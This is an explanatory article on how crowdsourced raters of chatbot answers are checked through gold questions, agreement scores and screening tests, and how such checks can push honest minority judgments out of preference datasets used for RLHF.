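# Agreement-based quality control in crowdsourced annotation and the pressure to conform

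## How raters are checked, and three ways a minority judgment can be lost

Crowdsourced annotation means paying many people, usually over the internet, to label data or judge a computer system's output. The people who do the work are raters (much of the literature calls them annotators or labellers). The requester is the company or researcher who posts the work, sets the checks and decides whether to pay. For two decades the best-known marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005 and stopped taking submissions on 30 September 2026. By then many academic requesters had moved to Prolific, a platform geared to research. AI companies often buy the work from specialist firms such as Scale AI or Appen.

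Chatbot developers use raters to read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They collect these choices in a preference dataset and use it to train a model to give the kind of answer that raters chose. Most of these comparisons have no answer key, so requesters often judge raters by how well their choices match those of the requester or other raters. This catches people who click at random, but it may also teach honest people to report whatever they expect others to report, and it may push out those who refuse.

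### From one comparison to a trained model

A user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Answer A is a secular reminder that healing takes time, and Answer B is a wish that the user's faith will bring them strength. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to illustrate how people with different values want different things from the same chatbot. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A and 30% prefer B, and all of them have read both answers carefully.

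Before any rater sees the pair, the requester has chosen the prompt, had a model write the answers and drafted the instructions. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did this for Community Alignment, a dataset built with 3,603 raters in five countries. They told raters to go by their own opinion and to ignore "what you think the company or others might value". They also took care over which answers raters were offered. When they sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. If both answers to the grieving user had been secular, the 30% could not have voted for the kind of answer they preferred, and no check on raters could have fixed that.

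The requester then stores the rater's choice with the prompt and the two answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the next steps in the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If several raters judged the same pair, the requester merges their choices, for instance by majority vote. The developer uses the result to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly.

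A common formula for the reward model, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, also use, is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If 70% of the stored choices favour A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores, r_A − r_B, is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 80% favour A, the gap is about 1.39. If the requester stores only the majority's verdict, all the data on this pair favour A, and the fit keeps improving as the gap widens, without limit. Training moves the chatbot towards A in every case, and the size of the minority affects only how strongly.

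### The checks, and why requesters want them

Requesters have several standard tools for checking raters. A gold question is an item whose answer the requester has fixed in advance and mixed in with the real work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, treats it as routine to flag raters whose accuracy on such items falls below a threshold. Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same answer to the same item. Some measures of it, such as Krippendorff's alpha, correct for agreement expected by chance. Rejection is a requester's refusal to accept and pay for submitted work. It lowers the rater's approval rate, the share of past work that requesters have accepted, which other requesters use to decide who may take new work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the requester alone decided whether to reject work and had 30 days to do so. Some requesters also use a matching payment,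 a bonus or penalty that depends on whether a rater's answer matches another rater's or the majority's.

These tools exist because careless work is common. In experiments from 2010, Eickhoff and de Vries (2011), in *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*, asked raters whether web pages were relevant to search queries, and judged 38% of the workers to be cheating. The figure was 2% on a less routine task, rating how suitable web pages were for children. They made these judgments by hand from four signs: agreement with gold answers, agreement with other raters, working time, and a trick question that anyone who had opened the page could answer. The last two didn't depend on opinion, but the first two could have led them to judge an honest dissenter a cheat. That risk is small for search relevance but would be larger in the case of the grieving user.

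Chatbots have since given raters a new way to avoid the work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI-written answers from 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although everyone they recruited had an approval rate above 98%. They inferred this from copying and pasting and from participants' admissions, and could not confirm it. People are also more tempted to use a chatbot when typing out an opinion than when picking one of two answers. Still, a gap that wide leaves little doubt that a high approval rate is weak evidence of care. Of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 told Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, that they had seen AI-written ones, and 17 of those 44 had rejected submissions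 because of it.

A requester with an answer key could mark raters' work against it, but preference data rarely come with one. Liu and colleagues point out that raters may legitimately prefer different answers, so there is typically no "true label". *Users as Annotators* (2025) also says such labels often don't exist. Experts could review the work, but an expert asked about the grieving user would also be giving a preference. Requesters can instead compare raters with one another, which is cheap and needs no answer key.

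How well the comparison works depends on the question. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin, and who therefore matches a randomly chosen careful rater half the time on any question. On an easy question, where 95% of careful raters choose the same answer, those raters match a careful colleague 95% of the time, and the coin-flipper stands out. On the 70/30 question, an A-rater matches 70% of the time, the coin-flipper 50%, and an honest B-rater 30%. Judged on that item alone, a B-rater who read both answers looks worse than the coin-flipper. Averaging over many items softens this, since most B-raters will side with the majority on easier questions, but it does not help someone whose views differ from the majority's on a whole class of prompts, such as those about religion.

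There is some direct evidence that raters who agree with each other are more careful. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how raters read the answers they were comparing, found that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed. Going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed, which looks more like hesitation over a close call than carelessness. But raters can also agree without being careful. Eickhoff and de Vries noticed that workers who make educated guesses are very hard to catch because they largely match both the gold answers and the crowd. Xu and Malkin found that the suspected AI-written answers were closer to one another in meaning than the human ones were, so raters who rely on chatbots might agree with each other rather well.

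### Changed answers, removed raters, outvoted answers

If 200 careful raters answer the 70/30 question, and 140 prefer A and 60 prefer B, the 60 judgments for B can disappear from the final data in three ways.

Some of them may report A because they expect most people to choose it and think they could lose money or future work if their answer doesn't match. This is conformity, which means reporting the answer one expects others to give instead of one's own judgment. If 20 of the 60 do it, the requester records 160 votes for A and 40 for B, an 80/20 split.

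A minority judgment can also be lost by selection, when everyone answers honestly but the requester removes some of the B-raters and their votes. If 25 of them go, 140 votes for A and 35 for B remain, which is again 80/20. Practice varies considerably. Coyne contrasts two projects from 2022. OpenAI counted it against prospective raters if they agreed with its own researchers less than 75% of the time, while Anthropic banned a few people for very poor work and otherwise did not filter on agreement. For the Polish language model described in *PLLuM* (2025), only raters whose agreement with expert labels met a threshold could go on to the real work. Other removals have no obvious bearing on opinion. Zhang and colleagues dropped more than 350 raters for failing several quality checks, including test items that A-raters and B-raters could pass equally easily because only one answer was relevant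 to the prompt.

In the last case, loss by aggregation, all 60 votes for B reach the requester, who counts them and declares A the winner. This also happens with small panels. If three raters drawn at random from this population vote on each pair, A wins about 78% of the time, and with five raters about 84%. A requester may also discard the contested item, which removes the majority's votes too. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a dataset that lost 15% of its samples because raters reached no consensus on the better output.

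Of the three, only conformity makes a rater's answer false. Removed and outvoted raters both reported their real judgments, and a requester who kept their answers can put them back or count them differently. When a rater who prefers B reports A, the preference for B is not recorded, so no later method of counting can recover it.

The two 80/20 splits also show why a researcher cannot tell from a finished dataset which loss occurred. To detect conformity, a researcher has to vary the check while keeping the raters and questions comparable, and see whether the answers change. Detecting selection requires records of who was removed and how they had answered. For aggregation, the individual votes from before the merge are enough. Outsiders seldom get any of this. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, found nothing in the reports on Google's early Gemini models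 about how the company screened its raters or whether it filtered their preferences.

The example generously assumes that all 60 raters who chose B hold a settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same or equivalent material more than once. One rater had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. On pairs of dangerous requests that differed only in wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. Some of the votes for both A and B are surely this unstable. Honest dissent, meaning a careful answer that sincerely differs from the majority's, therefore accounts for only part of the minority share in a dataset. However, removing unstable raters can change the majority verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least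 consistent ones, the verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters also tended to be stricter.

### Two older theories of silenced opinion

Social scientists described people hiding unpopular views long before anyone paid raters to compare chatbots. AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence* traces the theory to the West German election of 1965, when the two main parties were level in voters' intentions but expectations about the winner swung sharply. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who published the theory in 1974, argued that people who sense that they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the view look rarer than it is, which leads more of its holders to keep quiet. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification, which he defines as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference",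 in a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. Kuran's idea is closer to conformity among raters, since a rater who wants to be paid has to submit an answer. Raters on Mechanical Turk could return a task without harming their rating, but they earned nothing for it.

Neither theory fully applies to crowdsourced annotation. Raters work alone, and colleagues never learn which answers they chose, so they have little reason to fear isolation. They have more reason to worry about the requester, who controls their pay. Raters also usually cannot see one another's answers, which removes most of the feedback that drives the spiral. They have to guess what the majority thinks from the instructions, past rejections or their idea of what an AI company wants to hear. An A-rater who mistakenly expects most people to favour B may report B, which would make the minority look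 larger than it is.

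## Deciding whether raters should report their own view, a rule or a guess about others

A requester can fairly mark a rater down for disagreeing only if it knows what it asked the rater to report. A mismatch may well be a mistake if the rater was applying a rule, but it may just be a different opinion if the rater was giving one. The requester should settle this when it words the question, before it puts any check in place.

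### Descriptive and prescriptive tasks

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named the two options, and later work has adopted its terms. In a descriptive task, the requester wants raters' own judgments and treats the labels as a very detailed survey. In a prescriptive task, the requester writes one view into the guidelines and wants raters to apply it even if they disagree. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs a descriptive task, while an engineer enforcing a social media company's content policy needs a prescriptive one.

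Röttger and colleagues want requesters to choose between asking raters for their own views and asking them to apply a rule, but they don't rank the two approaches. Without that choice, the labels neither show what people believe nor apply any one belief consistently. Of the 11 English hate speech and abuse datasets they reviewed, they judged only five to be closely aligned with either approach. Two fitted neither. For one of those two, the requesters had written 11 detailed criteria, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which leaves raters to rely on their own opinions.

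To show how much the choice matters, they randomly assigned 60 Mechanical Turk raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked raters in the first group whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and told them to disregard what others might think. They asked the second group whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, gave them detailed guidelines and told them to put their own feelings aside. The third group got the same question as the second, but with a short definition instead of the guidelines.

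Two raters from the first group gave the same label 73.9% of the time on average. In the second group they did so 93.7% of the time, and in the third 72.5%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so Röttger and colleagues also calculated Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 for the three groups. The first group's 74% agreement rate was only about 7 percentage points above chance, which can be calculated from its kappa as about 67%. Chance agreement was that high because raters used one of the two labels much more than the other.

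Agreement was 20 percentage points higher in the second group because its raters were asked a different question. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that they were better workers. The size of the gap is partly due to the choice of posts, since Röttger and colleagues used only those on which three earlier raters had split two to one. They also measured consistency, not accuracy, so the second group could have shared a misreading of the guidelines.

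The third group's instructions are probably the closest to those often used to collect preference data. These raters had a rule to apply, but it lacked the detail to decide the hard cases, and they seem to have fallen back on their own views. They disagreed about as much as the first group did, and the posts they disagreed on were not systematically different. A requester who tells raters to pick the "more helpful" answer and explains the term in two sentences may get the same result. Scoring those raters on agreement would then count differences of opinion as errors.

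### One pair of answers, three questions

The example of the grieving user from the previous section illustrates the difference. Of the 200 careful raters, 140 prefer the secular Answer A and 60 prefer the religious Answer B. Suppose the user has not mentioned religion, and the requester's guidelines say the chatbot should not bring it up first.

| Question | What an honest B-rater answers | What would make that answer wrong |
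|---|---|---|
| Which answer do you prefer? | B | A slip, or not having read the answers |
| Which answer follows the guidelines better? | A | Misreading the guidelines or the answers |
| Which answer would most people prefer? | A, if the rater judges the majority correctly | A bad guess about other people |

Suppose 140 of 200 raters prefer A and 60 prefer B. Asking for their own view records that split. Asking them to apply a rule that favors A produces 200 votes for A if everyone applies it correctly, and so does asking them to guess the majority view if everyone guesses correctly. The last two sets of votes look identical, but one records a policy and the other a forecast, and neither shows that 60 raters preferred B. Their preference is missing because the requester didn't ask for it, even though nobody lied, was removed or was outvoted. This does harm if someone later trains a model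 on those votes in the belief that they are preferences.

Agreement is a reasonable test when raters apply a rule, but a poor one when they report their own view. When they guess what others prefer, the right answer is what most people actually prefer, not what the other raters guess. If all the raters underestimate how many people would welcome a religious message, they will agree with each other and all be wrong. To mark the guesses, the requester would need to ask a decent sample of people for their own views.

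A fourth wording, "Which answer is better?", leaves raters to work out which of the three the requester means. Two careful raters can disagree because one reads it as a request for a personal opinion and the other as a request to apply the company's standards.

### Four reasons for disagreement

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) sort the sources of disagreement into flaws in task design, ambiguity in the text and differences in raters' perspectives. Their first category includes both unclear guidelines, which are the requester's fault, and poor work, which is the rater's, so the two are worth separating here.

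The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip, as when a rater who prefers A clicks on B, or skims B and misses the mention of faith. Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement, for example when the requester has not said whether a longer answer should count as better. The item can be ambiguous too. The user wrote that they were struggling with "a loss", which might mean a death or losing a job, and a rater who pictures a redundancy may find the religious message odd. Raters may also understand everything in the same way and still differ over whether a chatbot should talk about faith. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) similarly distinguishes topics on which people hold different opinions from cases where the item or the instructions can be read in more than one way.

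Low agreement is straightforward evidence against the rater only when it comes from slips or other carelessness. When the instructions are unclear, it is evidence against the requester. An ambiguous item will divide good raters, and often the best response is to supply the missing context. Differing values are what the requester set out to collect in a descriptive task, but they are a kind of error in a prescriptive one, where raters should apply the rule rather than their own view.

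A case study by Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, illustrates how hard these causes are to separate in practice. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate the stance of search results on debated questions, such as whether zoos should exist, using a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. In a pilot, 109 workers labelled 643 results, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21. Workers' own stances should not have affected their labels, since the job was to report the web page's stance, but the two were correlated (ρ = 0.27). Workers' first labels also correlated with their later ones (ρ = 0.31).

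Draws and colleagues suspected that ambiguous pages were the main problem. For the final round, they hand-picked pages with a clear stance and tightened the entry requirements, admitting only workers with an approval rate above 98% and a status that Amazon gave to strong performers. Alpha rose to 0.79 and neither correlation reappeared. However, they changed the pages, the workers and the number of topics (from two to nine) at the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The second round also had only 56 workers, and the statistical evidence that the two biases had gone was fairly weak.

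Dropping ambiguous web pages from a labelling task is defensible, as long as users of the data know about it. Dropping ambiguous pairs from preference data would be bad practice, because a test of clarity based on agreement would exclude most pairs that divide people by their values, including the pair of answers to the grieving user.

Röttger and colleagues say that agreement in a descriptive task can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well raters performed or how good the dataset is. That seems right for agreement averaged over a whole dataset, but a little too strong as a rule for every item. They themselves cite a survey in eight countries whose respondents differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but rated support for mass murder as very harmful everywhere. A rater who repeatedly calls support for mass murder harmless has probably stopped reading,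 even if the requester asked for personal opinions. A requester can therefore use agreement to catch careless work in a descriptive task, but only on items where honest people hardly ever differ.

### Telling raters to answer as others would

Some requesters have tried to remove the influence of raters' opinions by changing the question. In their workshop paper *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju studied a prescriptive task in which crowd workers label the wording of statements as "biased" or "neutral". They took ten controversial topics, including abortion and capital punishment, and chose four opinionated statements for each, two on either side. Workers received a guideline with examples, labelled the statements, and then rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with a central claim on each topic,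 such as "Abortion should be legal".

This let the researchers compare each worker's labels with that worker's opinions. They expected workers to see statements they agreed with as neutral. For instance, someone who wants abortion to be illegal would be more likely to apply the label "neutral" to a sentence that calls it murder, although the guideline concerns wording, not whether the claim is true.

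*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* reports that the main study, by Hube and colleagues (2019), found that workers with strong opinions produced biased labels. One remedy the study tried was to tell workers to label each statement as they expected most other workers would. Imagining other people's answers is meant to make workers step back from their own, so that opponents and supporters of abortion give more similar labels. *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions another remedy from the same study, making raters aware of their biases, which does not change the question they are asked.

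Asking workers to consider how others would answer is reasonable when they are labelling biased wording. The requester wants them to apply a standard rather than their own views on abortion, and other workers' likely answers roughly approximate that standard. But the workshop paper describes earlier research in which conservative workers saw more bias in political statements than moderates did, and moderates heavily outnumbered everyone else. In a workforce like that, workers who guess what "most other workers" would say are guessing what moderates would say.

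Duan and colleagues tested how well people guess what others think. They first asked 274 women and 272 men to rate the toxicity of online comments, collecting at least 50 ratings from each sex for each of 120 comments. This gave them the share of women and the share of men who found each comment toxic. They then asked 258 other people to estimate those shares. When an estimate cost as much as a direct rating, the estimates were often less accurate because, although they varied less, they were further off on average.

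Guesses about a group's views can be more accurate than direct ratings when there are few answers and less accurate when there are many, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of women find a comment toxic. If n women say whether they find it toxic, the share of yes answers is right on average, and its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 / n, or 0.21/n. Suppose also that n people guess the percentage, and that their guesses are typically 15 points too low, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected squared error of their average guess is 0.15² + 0.15²/n. With five answers, the guesses have the lower error, at 0.027 against 0.042. With 20 answers, the direct ratings have the lower error, at about 0.011 against 0.024, because collecting more guesses reduces only the second term.

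This fits another of their findings, that guesses can be worth having when the budget is small and the people whose opinion a requester wants are expensive to reach. They got the best estimates on a limited budget by combining many cheap guesses with a few direct ratings to correct them. It also shows a weakness of agreement as a measure of quality, because people's guesses can cluster tightly around the wrong number. A requester who looked only at how well the guesses matched would think they were accurate.

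When the requester wants the rater's own preference, the Hube remedy does much more harm. A rater who prefers B but expects most people to prefer A must report A to follow the instruction. The previous section called this conformity when raters do it to protect their pay, and the dataset loses the same information when the requester orders it. Estimated percentages, like those that Duan and colleagues collected, would at least keep a trace of the minority, which a single forecast of the winner would erase. A requester who wants both raters' own preferences and their guesses about others can ask two questions and store the answers separately.

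### What preference datasets ask for

Developers seldom publish their full instructions to raters, and the published ones differ a good deal. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, are an early example of combining a rule with raters' own views. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a prescriptive task, in which raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, using the company's explanation of each term. For borderline cases, however, OpenAI told raters to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them, which is a question about their own preference. The rule also varied, as raters were to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

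In the same year, Anthropic took the opposite approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues say that they largely let raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Raters agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. That is a poor score if raters were supposed to apply the researchers' standard, but if they were supposed to use their own judgment, it mostly reflects different tastes, along with an unknown amount of carelessness.

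Instructions and tests in more recent projects also vary. For Community Alignment in 2025, Zhang and colleagues told raters to go by their own opinion. That is about as descriptive as an instruction can be, and it closely resembles the wording Röttger and colleagues gave their first group. The entry test for raters on the Polish model PLLuM, from the same year, makes sense only if the experts' answers are the right ones, so it belongs with a prescriptive task.

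OpenAI's practice of screening raters by their agreement with its researchers suits the prescriptive half of its instructions but is a poor fit for the half that asks for raters' own preferences. Suppose a rater would rather receive B in a borderline case. The instructions say to choose B. But if the rater suspects that the researchers would choose A, and knows that the company compares their answers, choosing A is safer. The rater has then answered the third question in the table, with the researchers in the place of "most people". It would take experiments to show how often this happens, but mixed instructions make it easier, because a rater who guesses what the company wants can reasonably believe that guessing is part of the job.

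### The case for asking raters to apply a rule

Developers should not always ask raters for their personal preferences. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is responsible for what the chatbot does, and may reasonably want its own policy applied the same way every time. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for building a content moderation system for much the same reason, because two raters with different backgrounds will disagree about the same post and the system has to treat it in one way. When users ask for help making a weapon, a developer has good grounds for not letting the chatbot's answer depend on how permissive a particular group of raters is.

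People can also challenge a written rule. If a company publishes a guideline against raising religion unprompted, religious users can read it and object. Objecting would be much harder if the same tendency had emerged from thousands of unexplained votes. A rater who prefers B but picks A under that guideline has not misrepresented anything, because the requester never asked for the rater's own preference and nobody should read the vote as one.

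Agreement also has a proper role in prescriptive labelling. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in such a task as a reason to check whether raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. The requester needs a way to tell which. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually record only their label, and proposes that they also record the guideline behind it. If two raters choose different answers to the grieving user, and one cites the rule on religion while the other cites a rule on warmth, the requester has found a conflict in its own guidelines and has no reason to penalise either rater.

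But good guidelines are hard to write. Even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and raters fill the gaps with their own views. Those views may affect their ratings even where the rule is clear. *Whose truth is it anyway*, a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands with a close replication in the United States, found that raters' ideology and political knowledge could affect how they judged political stances. Röttger and colleagues also warn that whoever drafts the guidelines may disregard minority beliefs if the people who hold them are not involved. In a prescriptive task, the 60 B-raters can apply the rule faithfully, pass every check and still have no influence on the result, because their views could have counted only when the rule was being written.

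A descriptive task doesn't guarantee them much influence either. Röttger and colleagues say a requester needs dozens or even hundreds of raters from the right population to estimate the spread of opinion on a single item. They mention one project that used 641 raters and could cover only 15 items. Someone who collects three votes on the grieving user's pair has a 34% chance of recording no vote for B, even if everyone answers honestly. The minority view would still show up across many similar pairs if the requester keeps the individual votes and recruits enough people who hold it.

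## Gold questions and screening tests

A requester that knows what it wants raters to report can fix the answers to some items in advance and check raters' answers against them. Gold questions check raters while they work. A qualification test checks them beforehand, and only those who pass can start. Both require raters to match an answer key instead of each other, which is fair if the key is right. If the item is a matter of taste, though, a low score may show only that the rater disagreed with whoever wrote the key.

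### How the checks work

Someone has to decide the correct answers to gold questions before the questions can be used. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) wanted raters on Mechanical Turk to judge whether the products in an online shop's search results matched what the shopper had typed. They took their gold questions from results that the shop's own experts had already judged.

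Earlier raters can also supply the answer key. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI project in which Scale AI gave the task to a few trusted raters, kept the items on which several of them agreed, and used those as gold questions for a larger group of freelancers. Requiring agreement removes some contested items, but not all. Suppose three trusted raters judge the pair of answers to the grieving user, and people like them prefer the secular Answer A by 70 to 30. The probability that all three choose A is 0.7³, or about 0.34, and the probability that all three choose B is 0.3³, or about 0.03. The pair therefore has a 37% chance of becoming a gold question, and if it does, the fixed answer will be A more than nine times out of ten.

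More recently, researchers have used a reward model to pick the items and fix the answers, which the golden-question study described below tried out.

The requester then mixes the gold questions in with the real work. Le and colleagues made newcomers complete 20 of them before earning anything, and 116 of the 149 trainees passed. After that, raters saw five gold questions for every 20 ordinary ones. Scale AI varied the proportion according to its confidence in each rater. Both used gold questions to catch people who were not doing the job, but Le and colleagues also wanted to teach honest people who had misunderstood it. Raters therefore saw the right answer and the reason for it immediately after getting a gold question wrong. Le and colleagues warned raters with poor accuracy to reread the instructions, and then blocked them.

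Scale AI removed freelancers who did badly on the gold questions and threw away their data. *Users as Annotators* lists retraining, which is easier on the rater, as another common response to poor work.

In a prescriptive task, feedback helps raters learn the rules. A rater who learns that an iPhone case does not count as a match for "iphone" will probably apply the shop's rule better next time. In a descriptive task, the same kind of feedback marks raters' own preferences as wrong and shows them which ones to report instead.

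### The arithmetic of a pass mark

Suppose a requester sets ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight. If a rater gives the fixed answer to each question with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of passing is

P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, nine and ten right. A rater who agrees with the fixed answers 90% of the time passes with probability 0.93, while an equally careful rater who agrees with them 70% of the time passes with probability 0.38.

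If the 140 A-raters agree with the fixed answers 90% of the time and the 60 B-raters agree with them 70% of the time, about 130 A-raters and 23 B-raters will pass. The B-raters' share of the workforce falls from 30% to 15%, even though all 200 people read every question. This loss by selection happens before anyone labels a real item.

A longer test reduces the role of luck, but that doesn't help the dissenter unless the requester also lowers the pass mark:

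| How often the rater gives the fixed answer | Chance of passing at 8 of 10 | At 40 of 50 | At 32 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 38% | 8% | 86% |
| 50% (flips a coin) | 5% | under 0.01% | 3% |

With 50 questions and the same 80% standard, careful raters who agree with 70% of the gold answers nearly always fail, because their true agreement rate is below the standard and a long test measures it accurately. With a pass mark of 32, most of them pass, and very few raters who answer by coin flip do. The drawback for the requester is that each rater gives 50 answers that add nothing to the dataset.

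The formula treats every question alike, so it makes some tests look better than they are. Suppose that seven of the ten questions have an answer that any careful reader gives 95% of the time, and that the other three are about religion, with the secular answer fixed as correct. A B-rater who prefers the religious answer to all three and answers honestly can score no more than seven, and so cannot pass. Even the coin-flipper has a 5% chance. An A-rater who prefers all three secular answers passes more than 99% of the time. To pass, the B-rater has to choose at least one answer they don't prefer, so the test removes honest dissenters and rewards conformity. If the requester replaces the three religious questions with easy ones, A-raters and B-raters both pass about 99% of the time.

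### What a wrong answer measures

A wrong answer to a question of taste may reflect a different opinion or no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference judgments range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers that express no preference and were given only because the rater had to click on something. A rater with no preference may fail a taste item one day and pass it the next.

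In *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing*, Chai, Sun and Zhang (2024) point out that most quality control methods assume a limited set of possible answers, one of which is true. They say this holds for simple labelling but not for tasks such as translation and story writing, which have many acceptable answers. When annotators choose between two chatbot answers, often neither is the true one, although the task looks like simple labelling because there are only two options.

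Chai and colleagues define quality as meeting the requester's requirements. By that definition, a B-rater who gives an honest preference when asked for one has done good work, but can still fail the test.

### How the mix of gold answers affects raters

Raters learn from gold questions even when nobody intends it. If most of the fixed answers are the same, raters may start to expect that answer. Le and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting 255 raters into five groups and varying the mix of gold answers between them. Raters sorted search results into four categories, though nearly all the results were either "matching" or "not matching". The share of gold questions whose answer was "not matching" ranged from 8% in the first group to 84% in the last. Among the results used to measure accuracy, 83% were "not matching".

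| Gold answers that were "not matching" | Average accuracy of individual raters |
|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% |
| 23% | 70.8% |
| 47% | 74.9% |
| 56% | 76.3% |
| 84% | 79.0% |

Individual accuracy rose as the gold questions came to resemble the real work, but this does not show that the last group judged products better. Someone who clicked "not matching" every time would have been right 83% of the time, which is higher than any group's average. Raters in the last group correctly identified more of the "not matching" results than those in the first (83% against 70%), as one would expect if they simply used that label more freely. Le and colleagues concluded that honest workers form an idea of how common each answer is and apply it to later questions.

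The majority votes support this reading. Le and colleagues collected five judgments on each result, and the majority vote was most accurate in the third group, whose gold answers were the most evenly spread. It reached 87.7% there, about 13 percentage points above the average individual. The last group's raters were individually more accurate than the third group's, but their vote reached only 85%, a gain of 6 points. Voting corrects mistakes that raters make independently but not those they share, so the last group's raters probably shared more of their mistakes.

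Only 17 to 37 people in each group got through the training, so the difference between 85% and 87.7% may be partly chance. The share of "off topic" gold answers also varied between groups. Some workers may have had expectations from earlier versions of the job, in which about 80% of results were "matching".

The effect may not be as strong when people compare chatbot answers, but it requires only a lopsided answer key and raters who notice. If a company's gold questions nearly always favour the more cautious answer, or the secular one, a conscientious rater could reasonably conclude that the company wants such answers and start to choose them in close cases. Ziegler and colleagues ran into a related problem when they asked for scores from 1 to 10. They noted that if most scores were 7 or 8, simple strategies could fool the check. Balancing the gold answers is an easy precaution against both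 problems, though it doesn't help a rater who disagrees with those answers.

### A golden-question study with preference raters

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, applied gold questions to preference data, with a mathematical model and an experiment. The model is a standard one from economics, in which an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries. The rater chooses a level of effort θ between 0 and 1. In one version, θ is the chance that the rater answers a question with care instead of flipping a coin. In another, it enters the Bradley–Terry formula:

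P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r_A − r_B)))

With full effort (θ = 1) this is the ordinary formula, and with no effort it gives a 50% chance of choosing A. In the grieving user's case, where the score gap is 0.85, a rater chooses A 70% of the time with full effort and 60% of the time with half the effort.

The company estimates θ from the rater's answers to n gold questions and pays a bonus on top of the base wage if the estimate is high enough. Adding questions makes the result reliable more slowly than it would if raters' effort were fixed. If a longer test makes a pass almost certain, raters can save effort until they are only just above the passing threshold, where luck again affects whether they pass. Liu and colleagues proved that the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), even with the best possible contract. At that rate, going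 from 25 gold questions to 100 cuts the variance by a little under 60%. They recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred.

The model treats the 70/30 split as chance variation within each rater, as if everyone would choose A seven times out of ten. It cannot represent a careful rater who consistently prefers B on pairs of this kind, so such a rater will look as if they are making no effort.

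Liu and colleagues want gold questions to have near-certain answers, because differences of opinion would spoil the measurement. They also want the questions to look like the rest of the work, so that raters can't save their effort for the test. To find such items, they run a reward model over the data and choose those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched more than 90% of the recorded choices for the tenth of items with the most certain predictions.

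A filter based on certainty should exclude most contested pairs, but its accuracy depends on the reward model's training data. A model trained on all 200 votes on the grieving user would put the preference for A at about 70%, too uncertain for a gold question. If the requester had stored only the majority's verdict, training would have pushed the estimate towards 100%, and the filter could have accepted the pair as a gold question despite the minority's votes.

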